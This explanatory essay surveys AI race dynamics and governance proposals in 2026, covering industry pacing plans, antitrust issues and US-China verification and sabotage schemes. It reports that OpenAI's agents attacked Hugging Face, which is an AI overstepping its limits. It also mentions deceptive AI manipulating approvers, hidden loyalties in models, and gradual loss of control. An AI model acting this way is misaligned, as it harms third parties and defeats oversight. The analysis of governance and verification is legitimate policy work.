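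Hendrycks tells the story of the careful laboratory but considers it highly improbable. The company with no rivals is easier to imagine, because Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about current methods applies to a monopoly too. In Gan's model, some risk of catastrophe remains even when all the labs follow the same rule.

The world of 2026 fits best in the lower left. The leading companies were competing fiercely, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but people stopped the agents. The lower right contains two different failures, a system that people cannot stop and a gradual handover that nobody can reverse.

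Racing and losing control are therefore separate things, although one may make the other much more likely.

One hypothetical case does not fit the table neatly. Two hostile states have perfectly obedient military AI, and each lets its AI decide when to fire because the other side's AI reacts within seconds. Either government could switch its system off, but neither dares because it would then be defenceless. Both would like to put people back in charge. They still have control in the sense that their AI obeys them, but they have lost it in the sense that neither can safely take back the decision to fire unless the other does too.

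The single scale describes this case better than the table does because it treats control as a matter of degree. It explains why aligned AI might not be enough to keep people in charge, and why a careful company or country can't simply opt out. It also gives a reason to watch for a slow decline in human control as well as a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics such as the share of major business decisions that AI mostly makes. Anthropic's figure that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks is a similar metric.

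But such a figure leaves out whether people could take the work back. An autopilot may fly an aircraft for most of a journey, yet the pilots can take over at any moment. A company could let AI make a smaller share of its decisions and still be unable to manage without it. The scale also doesn't show who is in control. If a dictator ruled the world through obedient AI, a human being would be firmly in control, but nearly everyone else would have lost it.

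This becomes a serious problem when someone has to choose a remedy, because a fall on the scale could have several causes. A monopoly with a misaligned system needs better alignment and testing, and ending competition wouldn't help because it has no competitors. The two states with obedient weapons need an agreement that each can verify, and better alignment would hardly help them. Requiring people to approve important decisions could slow a gradual handover if all the rivals did it, but a deceptive system might get people to approve things they didn't understand.

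For this reason, studies that classify AI risks tend to keep these causes apart. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as an unintended result of many systems acting together. It concludes that much of the work of managing this risk has to happen after developers have built the AI, by guiding how society adopts it and making sure people can still meet their basic needs. Grey and Segerie likewise separate the dangers of a misaligned system from "systemic" ones, which can arise without any AI behaving badly, to show where action would be most effective, though they accept that most real cases will involve both. For example, a government that merged its AI companies to stop them racing would still have to find out whether the merged project's AI was aligned, without a competitor's AI to compare it with.

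## Can companies agree to slow down together?

Two companies can both want to slow down and still keep racing, because neither gains by stopping first. An agreement could slow both at the same time. It would have to limit something that matters, let someone check that each company complies, deter cheating, and stop companies outside the agreement from pulling ahead. During 2026, people in the AI industry went from asking for such limits in general terms to outlining a law.

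### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed it. Mowshowitz reported 1,224 signatures on 29 July in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

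The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The letter set no limits and provided for no inspections or penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore committed to nothing by endorsing it, and their endorsements are weak evidence that either would slow down. The letter may still have helped a little. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, rational firms race to disaster if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. When more than a thousand people at rival companies ask for a way to slow down, each company has some reason to doubt that its rivals will never stop.

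Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, only an enforceable agreement would work. But a company leader who would pause if everyone else did is in a trust dilemma instead, where good information about rivals might be enough.

### Amodei's September plan

In September, Amodei made a more definite proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of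 billions of dollars in damage.

He thinks pausing AI in 2023, when people were already proposing it, would have made little sense because researchers could have done nothing useful with the time. Models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models can teach researchers a great deal about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

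Greenblatt and Larsen make a similar argument for saving a lead until late in the race. On its own, this argument would justify waiting forever, because next year's models will always be better to study than this year's. Amodei's case for slowing down now therefore also depends on his claim that serious danger may be only months away. He lists more time for public debate as a benefit of slowing down now, but a pause in 2023 would have provided that too. Governments could also have used that pause to train inspectors and write rules, which they now have to do with the danger much closer.

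The plan begins with embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that evaluators at Anthropic will have an office pass, a desk and a work laptop, and will be free to publish their findings. METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training. Permanent evaluators could study that before an incident.

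Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But a bank supervisor represents an authority that can punish the bank, while an evaluator who finds a broken promise can only report it. Anthropic also invited its evaluators voluntarily and could dismiss them. Amodei called on governments to require every frontier company to bring in evaluators.

Outside evaluators hardly slow down the companies that accept them, so a company gains little by refusing them, and evaluators alone don't provide extra time. They make a later promise to slow down more believable, since a company with outsiders in the building would find it harder to race in secret. Sam Altman promised within a day that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right".

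Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast AI can advance unchecked. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing.

Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself. Amodei's company was winning the race, preparing to go public and, as Karpf notes, boasting of a potential $30 trillion market.

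A common limit can favour the leader. Suppose a rival is three months of full-speed work behind, and everyone agrees to go at half speed. The rival will now need six months to reach the leader's current position, so the leader can sell a better product for twice as long. A limit on only the most capable models would have the opposite effect, because rivals could keep catching up until they reached the limit. Karpf's objection is therefore strong against a pace that the companies negotiate among themselves, but weaker against embedded evaluators, who do not protect anyone's lead.

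### Why competition law gets in the way

A company may slow down on its own for any reason, but the law restricts what it can agree to with its competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If all car makers agreed not to improve their engines for a year, drivers would get worse cars and could not turn to a competitor for a better one. A court might see an agreement to improve AI more slowly in much the same way, even if the companies made it for safety.

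Amodei recognised the problem and asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss certain safety issues. Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, also known as xAI) for agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs are asking for three times their losses and a court order against the companies. Their complaint relies on press reports and executives' own statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They claim that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public,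 and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, but do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

These are only allegations, and several executives can support the same idea without having agreed to anything. But the case shows how competition law can discourage companies from building trust. Each company is more likely to stop if it can see that its rivals are willing to, and the plaintiffs are now using public promises that would show that willingness as their main evidence.

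According to Constantin, the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, so companies cannot get a waiver there. The EU has since created informal protection for standards agreed between competitors, but only for standards on sustainability.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an American exemption "a ruse". A broad exemption would be open to abuse, because executives allowed to discuss release dates could also discuss prices. A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid most of this problem, because companies could obey it without making agreements with one another.

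### The White House Accord

Washington was slow to offer such a law. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's warnings were meeting political intransigence. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, portrayed the alarm as a political ploy by the largest companies. He suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure had set off the new calls for reform (Hallas, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026). That suggestion, even if true, would not change what OpenAI's agents did in July.

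On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia as participants in the meeting. The Accord provides for four layers of protection around frontier models: controls put in place by each company, internal monitoring of those controls, independent audits, and board oversight of the whole arrangement.

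The companies promised all this voluntarily. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the Accord was called "morally binding", but it has no penalties, so a company that broke its word would risk little more than embarrassment. Gan expects the Accord to have a limited effect because it also doesn't restrict how fast companies develop AI.

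These omissions make the Accord easy to sign. A company that stays out gains almost nothing, because the signatories are not slowing down. The independent audits could matter more if they were compulsory, and Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force.

### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

At the end of November, Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

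| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block a release or internal training |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's |
| Speed limit | A waiting period before a much more capable model can help build the next one |
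| Pacing | No training or deployment past set levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match |

The power to block training is the greatest difference from the Accord. A company that failed a test would have to stop training, and its American rivals could not get ahead by skipping the test because the same law would bind them. Checks would also begin before a model's release, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested internally.

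The waiting period is the newest idea. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait has little effect on slow progress but a large effect on a runaway cycle in which each model quickly builds a better one. Suppose, as a simplification, that work on the next model cannot start until the wait is over. The total time for each generation would then be:

| Time to build one generation | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
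|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days | 270 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 120 days |
| 10 days | 24 days | 100 days |

A 90-day wait would make a six-month model generation take one and a half times as long. If AI had cut a generation to ten days, the same wait would make it take ten times as long. However fast AI became at research, a 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year, and a 14-day wait at most 26. The real slowdown would be smaller, because a company could use its staff and older models to keep working on the next model during the wait.

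Anthropic's experimental wait lasts only 14 days, and Parekh notes that a new model can still do safety and security work during that time. Anthropic has reason to be cautious about a longer wait, since it would be the only company delayed.

A legal wait would need a careful definition of "much more capable". If the wait applied only to a model at least 10% better on some measure than the one before, a company could make ten improvements of 9% each and more than double its score without waiting at all. Comparing each model with the last one that had completed the wait would prevent this. Evaluators would also have to police the exception for safety work. Training an agent not to cheat makes it both safer and a better product, so they would have to judge which purpose such a project served.

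### Is the plan regulatory capture?

Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Capture means an industry shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public. Audits and licensed tests can cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so the largest companies might welcome them as a way to keep competitors out.

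Some details of the plan count against this. Small companies far from the frontier would be exempt. Amodei also rejects two things that an industry seeking protection would usually want. He would leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule. Mowshowitz, who considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, agrees with him on both points. But critics have linked Anthropic to a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law.

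The danger of capture would grow as officials filled in the details. They would have to license the testers, decide which companies are near the frontier and set the capability levels that block training. The companies know far more about these questions than most officials do, so they would strongly influence the answers.

Terry (2026) says in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. That seems truer of Washington than of Anthropic's rivals. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. OpenAI's leaders want companies to prove that their safety measures work before they build more capable systems.

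Rival companies might support common rules because they fear losing control of AI, or because they expect the rules to protect them all from newcomers. Their agreement would be stronger evidence of fear if they accepted terms that could hurt them badly, such as letting a regulator cancel a training run they had already paid for.

### Slowing down only past a threshold

A rule that slows every company now has a downside even if the danger never arises. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes slowing AI research only if the automation of that research crosses set risk thresholds.

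IFP developed the idea in response to the July letter, which it found vague and poorly justified. It thinks the claim that companies are getting closer to automating their research is fairly well supported. The software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, have doubled in length about every seven months. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028, while METR predicted in a simple forecast that AI would do over 99% of it by 2032. IFP is much less sure how much automation would speed up progress, or how dangerous that would be.

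Under its proposal, experts would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to create severe risks, and at what level. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computers and staff out of that research. It could use them to serve customers and develop new applications, or to make AI safer and society better able to withstand it. The safety research might then allow the company to resume the automated work.

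People who disagree about the danger could still accept such a rule. Someone who thinks automation will never speed up research much should expect companies to stay below the threshold and the rule to cost them little. The rule would also be cheaper for companies than a pause that left their computers idle. The labs in Gan's model earn nothing from customers while they hold back, but a real company could rent out the computers it had stopped using for research. IFP even expects that AI could keep improving much faster than it does today.

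Amodei's plan also uses thresholds, but his would stop a model whose safety had fallen behind its capabilities, so a company could go faster by getting better at safety. IFP's thresholds would depend on the kind of research a company is automating, and could be reached before anyone knows how dangerous the resulting model is.

IFP's proposal is less complete than Amodei's. It gives no numbers for the thresholds and leaves open how far the government should influence where companies put their resources. An incentive may not be enough if the reward for finishing first is very large. A company close to a threshold would have a reason to understate how much of its research AI was doing. To make that harder to do, IFP recommends laws on transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It also wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the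 government body that would advise officials on these risks.

Even a well-chosen threshold could be useless if officials respond slowly. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it more than triples in a year. A government that took a year to respond after a company crossed the threshold would be dealing with much more capable systems than it had planned for. Thresholds therefore have to be low enough to allow for delay, so they will sometimes slow harmless research.

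IFP also wants to avoid rules that put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage. This is easier within one country, where a government can apply the same threshold to everyone.

### Rivals outside the agreement

As of early December 2026 there is no such federal rule, but Parekh points out that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. California may act sooner. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator are introducing a bill with "speed limits" of its own. A state law could apply to several leading companies at once without requiring them to agree with one another.

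Parekh writes that in September the heads of several AI companies backed Amodei on pacing within hours, but Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, dissented. Nvidia sells the chips that frontier companies use, so it could lose business if they slowed down. Tighter export controls on China, which Amodei also wants, could reduce its sales too.

No American law would slow developers in China. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. Two full 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead if American companies made no progress while they waited and Chinese developers carried on as before. The actual loss would be smaller, because American companies could still do other research, and Chinese developers who rely on copying them would have less to copy. But the losses would add up with each generation, so a rule that was acceptable for a year might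 not be acceptable for five.

Amodei wants Congress to help slow China too by passing the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. He rejects a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. Export controls could prolong the American lead and so allow a slower pace in the US.

They also make the plan look hostile from China's side. Some Chinese commentary describes pacing as a Cold War tactic. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States denies it the best chips and keeps its own lead, so Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that the aim is to slow China down more than America. American companies could weaken that suspicion by accepting a binding limit on their own speed first, but none is under one yet.

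## Could the United States and China hold each other to a slower pace?

If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The American and Chinese governments could instead make a binding agreement to slow down, but each would need to catch the other cheating early enough to respond.

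Three published proposals aim to let the United States and China hold each other to a slower pace. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario AI Futures Project released in July 2026, the two countries share control of the world's AI chips while AI keeps improving at a limited pace. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, relies on threats instead of a treaty.

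| Design | What it limits | How a country detects cheating | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | The pace of AI progress and the growth in chips | Chip tracking, monitored data centres, open research | Bargaining, then destruction of the new data centres |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The size of training runs, and dangerous research | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |
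| Threatened sabotage | Any attempt to dominate through AI | Mainly espionage | Sabotage and, at worst, military attack |

### Slowing down without stopping

Plan A is a recommendation and not a forecast. The scenario assumes that the United States chooses wisely and that China acts in its own interest, including by cheating where that would pay. Without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. With one, events go as follows:

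| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The two countries make a deal, declare their data centres and stop new training runs while they negotiate the details |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes below a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise together |
| 2032 | The United States may have at most 80 million robots and chips equal to 5 billion H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip |
| About 2035 | Progress pauses when AI matches top human experts at almost all tasks |
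| 2040 | People hand some control to AI systems they have good reason to trust, and superintelligence follows |

Most of the safety work happens in the five years after 2035, when huge numbers of expert-level systems study alignment inside guarded data centres. If they don't solve it, the pause can continue. This is the same bet on AI doing safety research that Greenblatt and Larsen recommend to a single company, but with years instead of months to check the results.

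"Total research transparency" makes the rules workable. AI companies would have to publish their training methods and let outsiders run experiments on their models, though the models themselves and customers' data would stay protected. Companies would then have little reason to race, just as Gan's labs have little reason to when they publish everything.

The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at METR, describes how evaluators work without full transparency. METR had to explain in advance why each detail it wanted to publish about a company mattered for safety. The companies could remove details from the report, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss everything they had learned. If companies were fully transparent, researchers at their rivals could spot a dangerous practice and object immediately. But the companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets, and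 the United States would give up much of its lead.

AI Futures Project's main reason for letting AI improve during the deal is that treaties don't last. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, points out that the American and Russian nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the scenario's own analysis gives the deal about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk is the same every year, the deal has roughly an even chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040. A halt with the same yearly risk would have only a 14% chance of lasting 30 years.

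That is a good reason to use the time well, but not necessarily to build more capable AI. A long halt could end with the problem unsolved and the race starting again if alignment research needs stronger systems. But if those systems are too dangerous to study, Plan A carries a risk that a halt would avoid. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects people and AI working together on alignment to reach wrong answers. He still thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop.

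### Finding the chips

Both Plan A and the MIRI draft rely on advanced AI needing large numbers of specialised chips. Only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Existing chips are harder to trace, but most are in buildings that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and sales records would lead to many of the others. AI Futures Project thinks the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

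Inspectors would need to do more than find the chips, because a data centre that runs an existing model for customers looks much like one that trains a new model. But in ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips constantly exchange large updates to the model, while running a finished model mostly means sending text in and out. Inspectors could therefore remove the fastest connections and limit the rest. At 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update for a model with a trillion parameters would take about 28 hours, assuming one byte per parameter. Methods of training with less communication already exist, so this limit would slow secret training rather than prevent it.

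A second check is to examine the computing work itself. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record a data centre's network traffic, and separate computers that repeat some of the work to see whether the results match. The two countries would not need to agree on a chip that both trusted. If inspectors repeated only one computation in a thousand, chosen at random, a cheater who disguised 5,000 forbidden computations would have less than a 1% chance of escaping notice.

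This technology is not ready. *Introducing Plan A* expects its development to take one or two years, while *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates a few years of serious effort. Inspectors who repeat a computation might learn the company's secrets, so they would have to work on computers cut off from the outside world. Money is a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in an interview with Kokotajlo, report an initial cost of less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the cost of each new data centre.

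### A limit on training

MIRI's draft limits the total number of calculations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one simple piece of arithmetic such as an addition or multiplication. The draft sets two thresholds:

| Total computation for training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
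| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation as the limit allows, so nobody could train it again under the treaty, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and a limit that was too high could be disastrous.

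Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect ordinary computers. The 16-chip limit fits the training thresholds fairly well. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower threshold, where monitoring begins, but two years to reach the upper one, where training is banned. A small group could therefore break the monitoring rules, but could not quickly train a model above the ban.

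A large hidden stock of chips, however, could run large computations quickly. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader cites the scenario's estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before a deal without giving the United States clear proof. The middle estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. In principle, that many chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 11 minutes. The estimate is for the end of the decade, when there will be many more chips than in 2025, which is a reason to start counting them early.

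Limits on computation also weaken as methods improve, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a little over four years from now a developer could do with 10²² FLOP what takes 10²⁴ today, and would then need no approval. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty impossible to verify. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers, and check that the medium-sized training runs use only approved methods.

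The research ban is the hardest part of the draft to enforce. Researchers can develop ideas anywhere, so their work is harder to detect than a chip factory, and the same idea might improve both a medical program and a general-purpose model. Without the ban, though, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers as research reduced the computing power needed to train advanced models.

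In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their draft would work if governments adopted it at once, but warned that delay could make it less effective. A treaty that restricts only the training of new models would not prevent existing models from doing what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face eight months later. Governments would also have to control how companies run existing models, which requires more intrusive inspections.

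### How late is too late?

Whether a treaty can survive cheating depends on how quickly the other side finds out and on how far ahead it was at the start. Suppose that the United States is six months ahead of China, measured in progress at full speed. The two countries agree either to halt or to advance at half speed, and China secretly breaks the agreement. If the secret project runs at speed v and the agreed pace is g, it closes the gap in

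6 / (v − g) months,

as long as v is greater than g. Otherwise it never catches up.

| Speed of the secret project | Agreed pace is half speed | Agreed pace is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 25% | Never | 24 months |
| 10% | Never | 60 months |

If the United States needs six months to detect the project and three to respond, it acts in time in every case except a full-speed project during a halt. If detection takes ten months, a full-speed project also succeeds when the agreed pace is half speed.

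A shorter lead makes the agreement much more fragile. With a lead of two months, all the times in the table fall by two-thirds. A full-speed project would then catch up in two or four months, and even a project running at quarter speed would catch up with a halted rival in eight. A response that took nine months would be too late in all three cases.

China would likewise worry about the United States cheating. If China thought a 12-month lead would let the United States dominate it, the times in the first table would also show how long the United States would need to extend its lead from six months to twelve.

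Chip tracking helps by keeping v low. AI Futures Project argues that a project with about 1% of the world's chips could not keep up with companies openly advancing with the rest, and in one version of its scenario it gives a secret Chinese project less than a 10% chance of winning. A reader of its blog objected that China might sign and cheat anyway, because slowing the United States would be a gain in itself. But China would also get that gain by keeping the agreement. A secret project would add a small chance of victory but, if discovered, would put the American slowdown at risk.

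The example is about who gets ahead, but a project can lose control of its AI even if it is behind. Under Plan A, a secret laboratory could copy the methods that others published. It might remain years behind and still build an AI it could not stop, without any of the open projects' precautions. A halt would give the laboratory less to copy, so it may protect better against a secret project losing control, even though continued progress protects better against a rival secretly winning the race.

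### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* assumes much less cooperation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state will not let a rival gain overwhelming power through AI if it can prevent this, and that AI projects are easy enough to damage that it usually can. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would respond to a threatening project in steps:

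1. It spies on the project to learn how far it has advanced.
2. It sabotages the project in secret, for example by having an insider tamper with the training data or hackers quietly spoil a training run.
3. It attacks openly through computer networks, perhaps by disabling a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. It attacks the data centres physically.
5. It threatens or attacks other targets, which could lead to a wider war.

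The early steps resemble the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat will be enough and that states will rarely have to go beyond the early steps.

David Abecassis, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, replied in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs conditions that states have not yet created. Each side has to know what would trigger an attack, and the trigger has to come early enough for sabotage to work. "Trying to dominate through AI" is too vague a trigger. A ban on training runs above a certain size would give both sides a clearer line, but they would need something like the MIRI draft's system for checking compliance.

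Detection is the weakest point in the comparison with nuclear weapons. Radar can show that a missile is in the air, but an AI project on the verge of a breakthrough may look from outside like any other busy data centre. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney make this objection in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), and they also doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a project. Each side can be sure that nuclear retaliation would be devastating, whereas a cyberattack may do little damage, and the developer may have copies of its model elsewhere.

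Sabotage that only delays a project has to continue as long as the danger lasts. Suppose one successful attack every six months sets a developer back two months. The developer still advances at two-thirds of full speed, and it learns to defend itself better each time. Such attacks could not replace an agreement, though they might give the two countries more time to reach one.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr share these doubts about detection and effectiveness, and add that the policy could start the war it is meant to prevent. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens a state that attacks first, this policy threatens a possibly nuclear-armed state for what it is building on its own territory. A state that doubts it will see its rival's breakthrough coming, or expects the rival's data centres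 to become better protected, has a reason to attack early.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states could make the standoff safer by agreeing in advance on what each step of escalation means, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks because of a false alarm. These proposals are sensible, but rivals that could agree on inspections would already have much of what they need for a treaty. Threats of sabotage are more useful as a last resort for enforcing an agreement than as a replacement for one.

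### What happens when the deal breaks down

Plan A includes such a last resort. It allows the world's stock of chips to grow up to fourfold a year, because the economy and alignment research would both use them. After three years at that rate, there would be 64 times as many. If the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed the chips, a new race would go much faster than the one the deal had stopped. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls this the "dry tinder" problem.

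In the scenario, the two countries hold each other to the deal through "mutually assured compute destruction". *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the passage in which China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal ended, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, but China would destroy them first. The United States would likewise destroy its data centres in Mongolia. Both countries would be left with roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

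This is safer than an attack on a rival's territory, and both sides would have agreed to it beforehand. But the loss may not be equal. If the American economy came to depend more on AI than China's did, China could use the threat of ending the deal to win a dispute over trade or Taiwan. A critic makes this point in the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* and adds that each government would have to trust the other never to use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI.

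The same critique notes that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers in 2031 how to build AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators consider it safe. The two presidents bargain, make threats and shout until China gives in. A real agreement would need a better method, since neither government would want to learn the rules during a crisis. AI Futures Project replied that even transparency without a fixed procedure would be better than the present situation, and that it would welcome a specific proposal.

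One option is the arrangement in the MIRI draft, where a joint technical body runs the limits and inspections under a council led by the United States and China. Technical staff could settle routine questions, such as whether a training run exceeded 10²² FLOP. But whether a new method is too dangerous would remain a political question, and if the two countries disagreed, nobody could break the tie.

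### Who watches the inspectors?

Government powers strong enough to stop a secret AI project would also be useful to a dictator. Under Plan A, equipment in every large data centre would record what went in and out. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that this would give governments access to almost everything people do with AI, at a time when people might be using it for nearly all their work and many of their private decisions.

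The scenario sets aside some computing for customers with a guarantee that nobody keeps their data, but according to the critic, the amount is very small. Worldwide, chips equal to 100,000 H100s would have the full guarantee, 100 million would have a partial one, and 100 billion would have none, so the full guarantee would cover about a millionth of the total. Kokotajlo's colleagues replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share had such protection.

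Even under a generous guarantee, neither country would have much reason to protect the privacy of the other's citizens. Each would watch the other for secret training runs, because it would suffer if it missed one, but it would not suffer if the other government spied on its own people. Courts, legislatures and independent auditors inside each country would have to protect that privacy, and some countries have none that can overrule the government.

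Personal computers probably won't need to be monitored for some time. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate that training one frontier model on them would take 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organise in secret. But they would need monitoring if training methods improved so much that a few home computers were enough, so people who care about privacy might have a reason to accept limits on AI research.

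Power could become even more concentrated without a treaty. Scher and colleagues expect that a private company would then build superintelligence with little public oversight, perhaps leaving one to ten people in control of it. If the system obeyed them, they would have far more power than a chip inspector. AI Futures Project also argues that open research would let companies in many countries catch up, and make it harder to hide a secret loyalty in a model that an army uses.

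Limits on the inspectors' powers partly determine which danger is greater. The equipment could report only whether a data centre was training a forbidden model, without showing customers' messages to anyone. Engineers are working on mathematical proofs that would make this possible, but the proofs still take too much computing power to use widely. A government that started inspections before the proofs were ready might have little reason to give up the extra access later.

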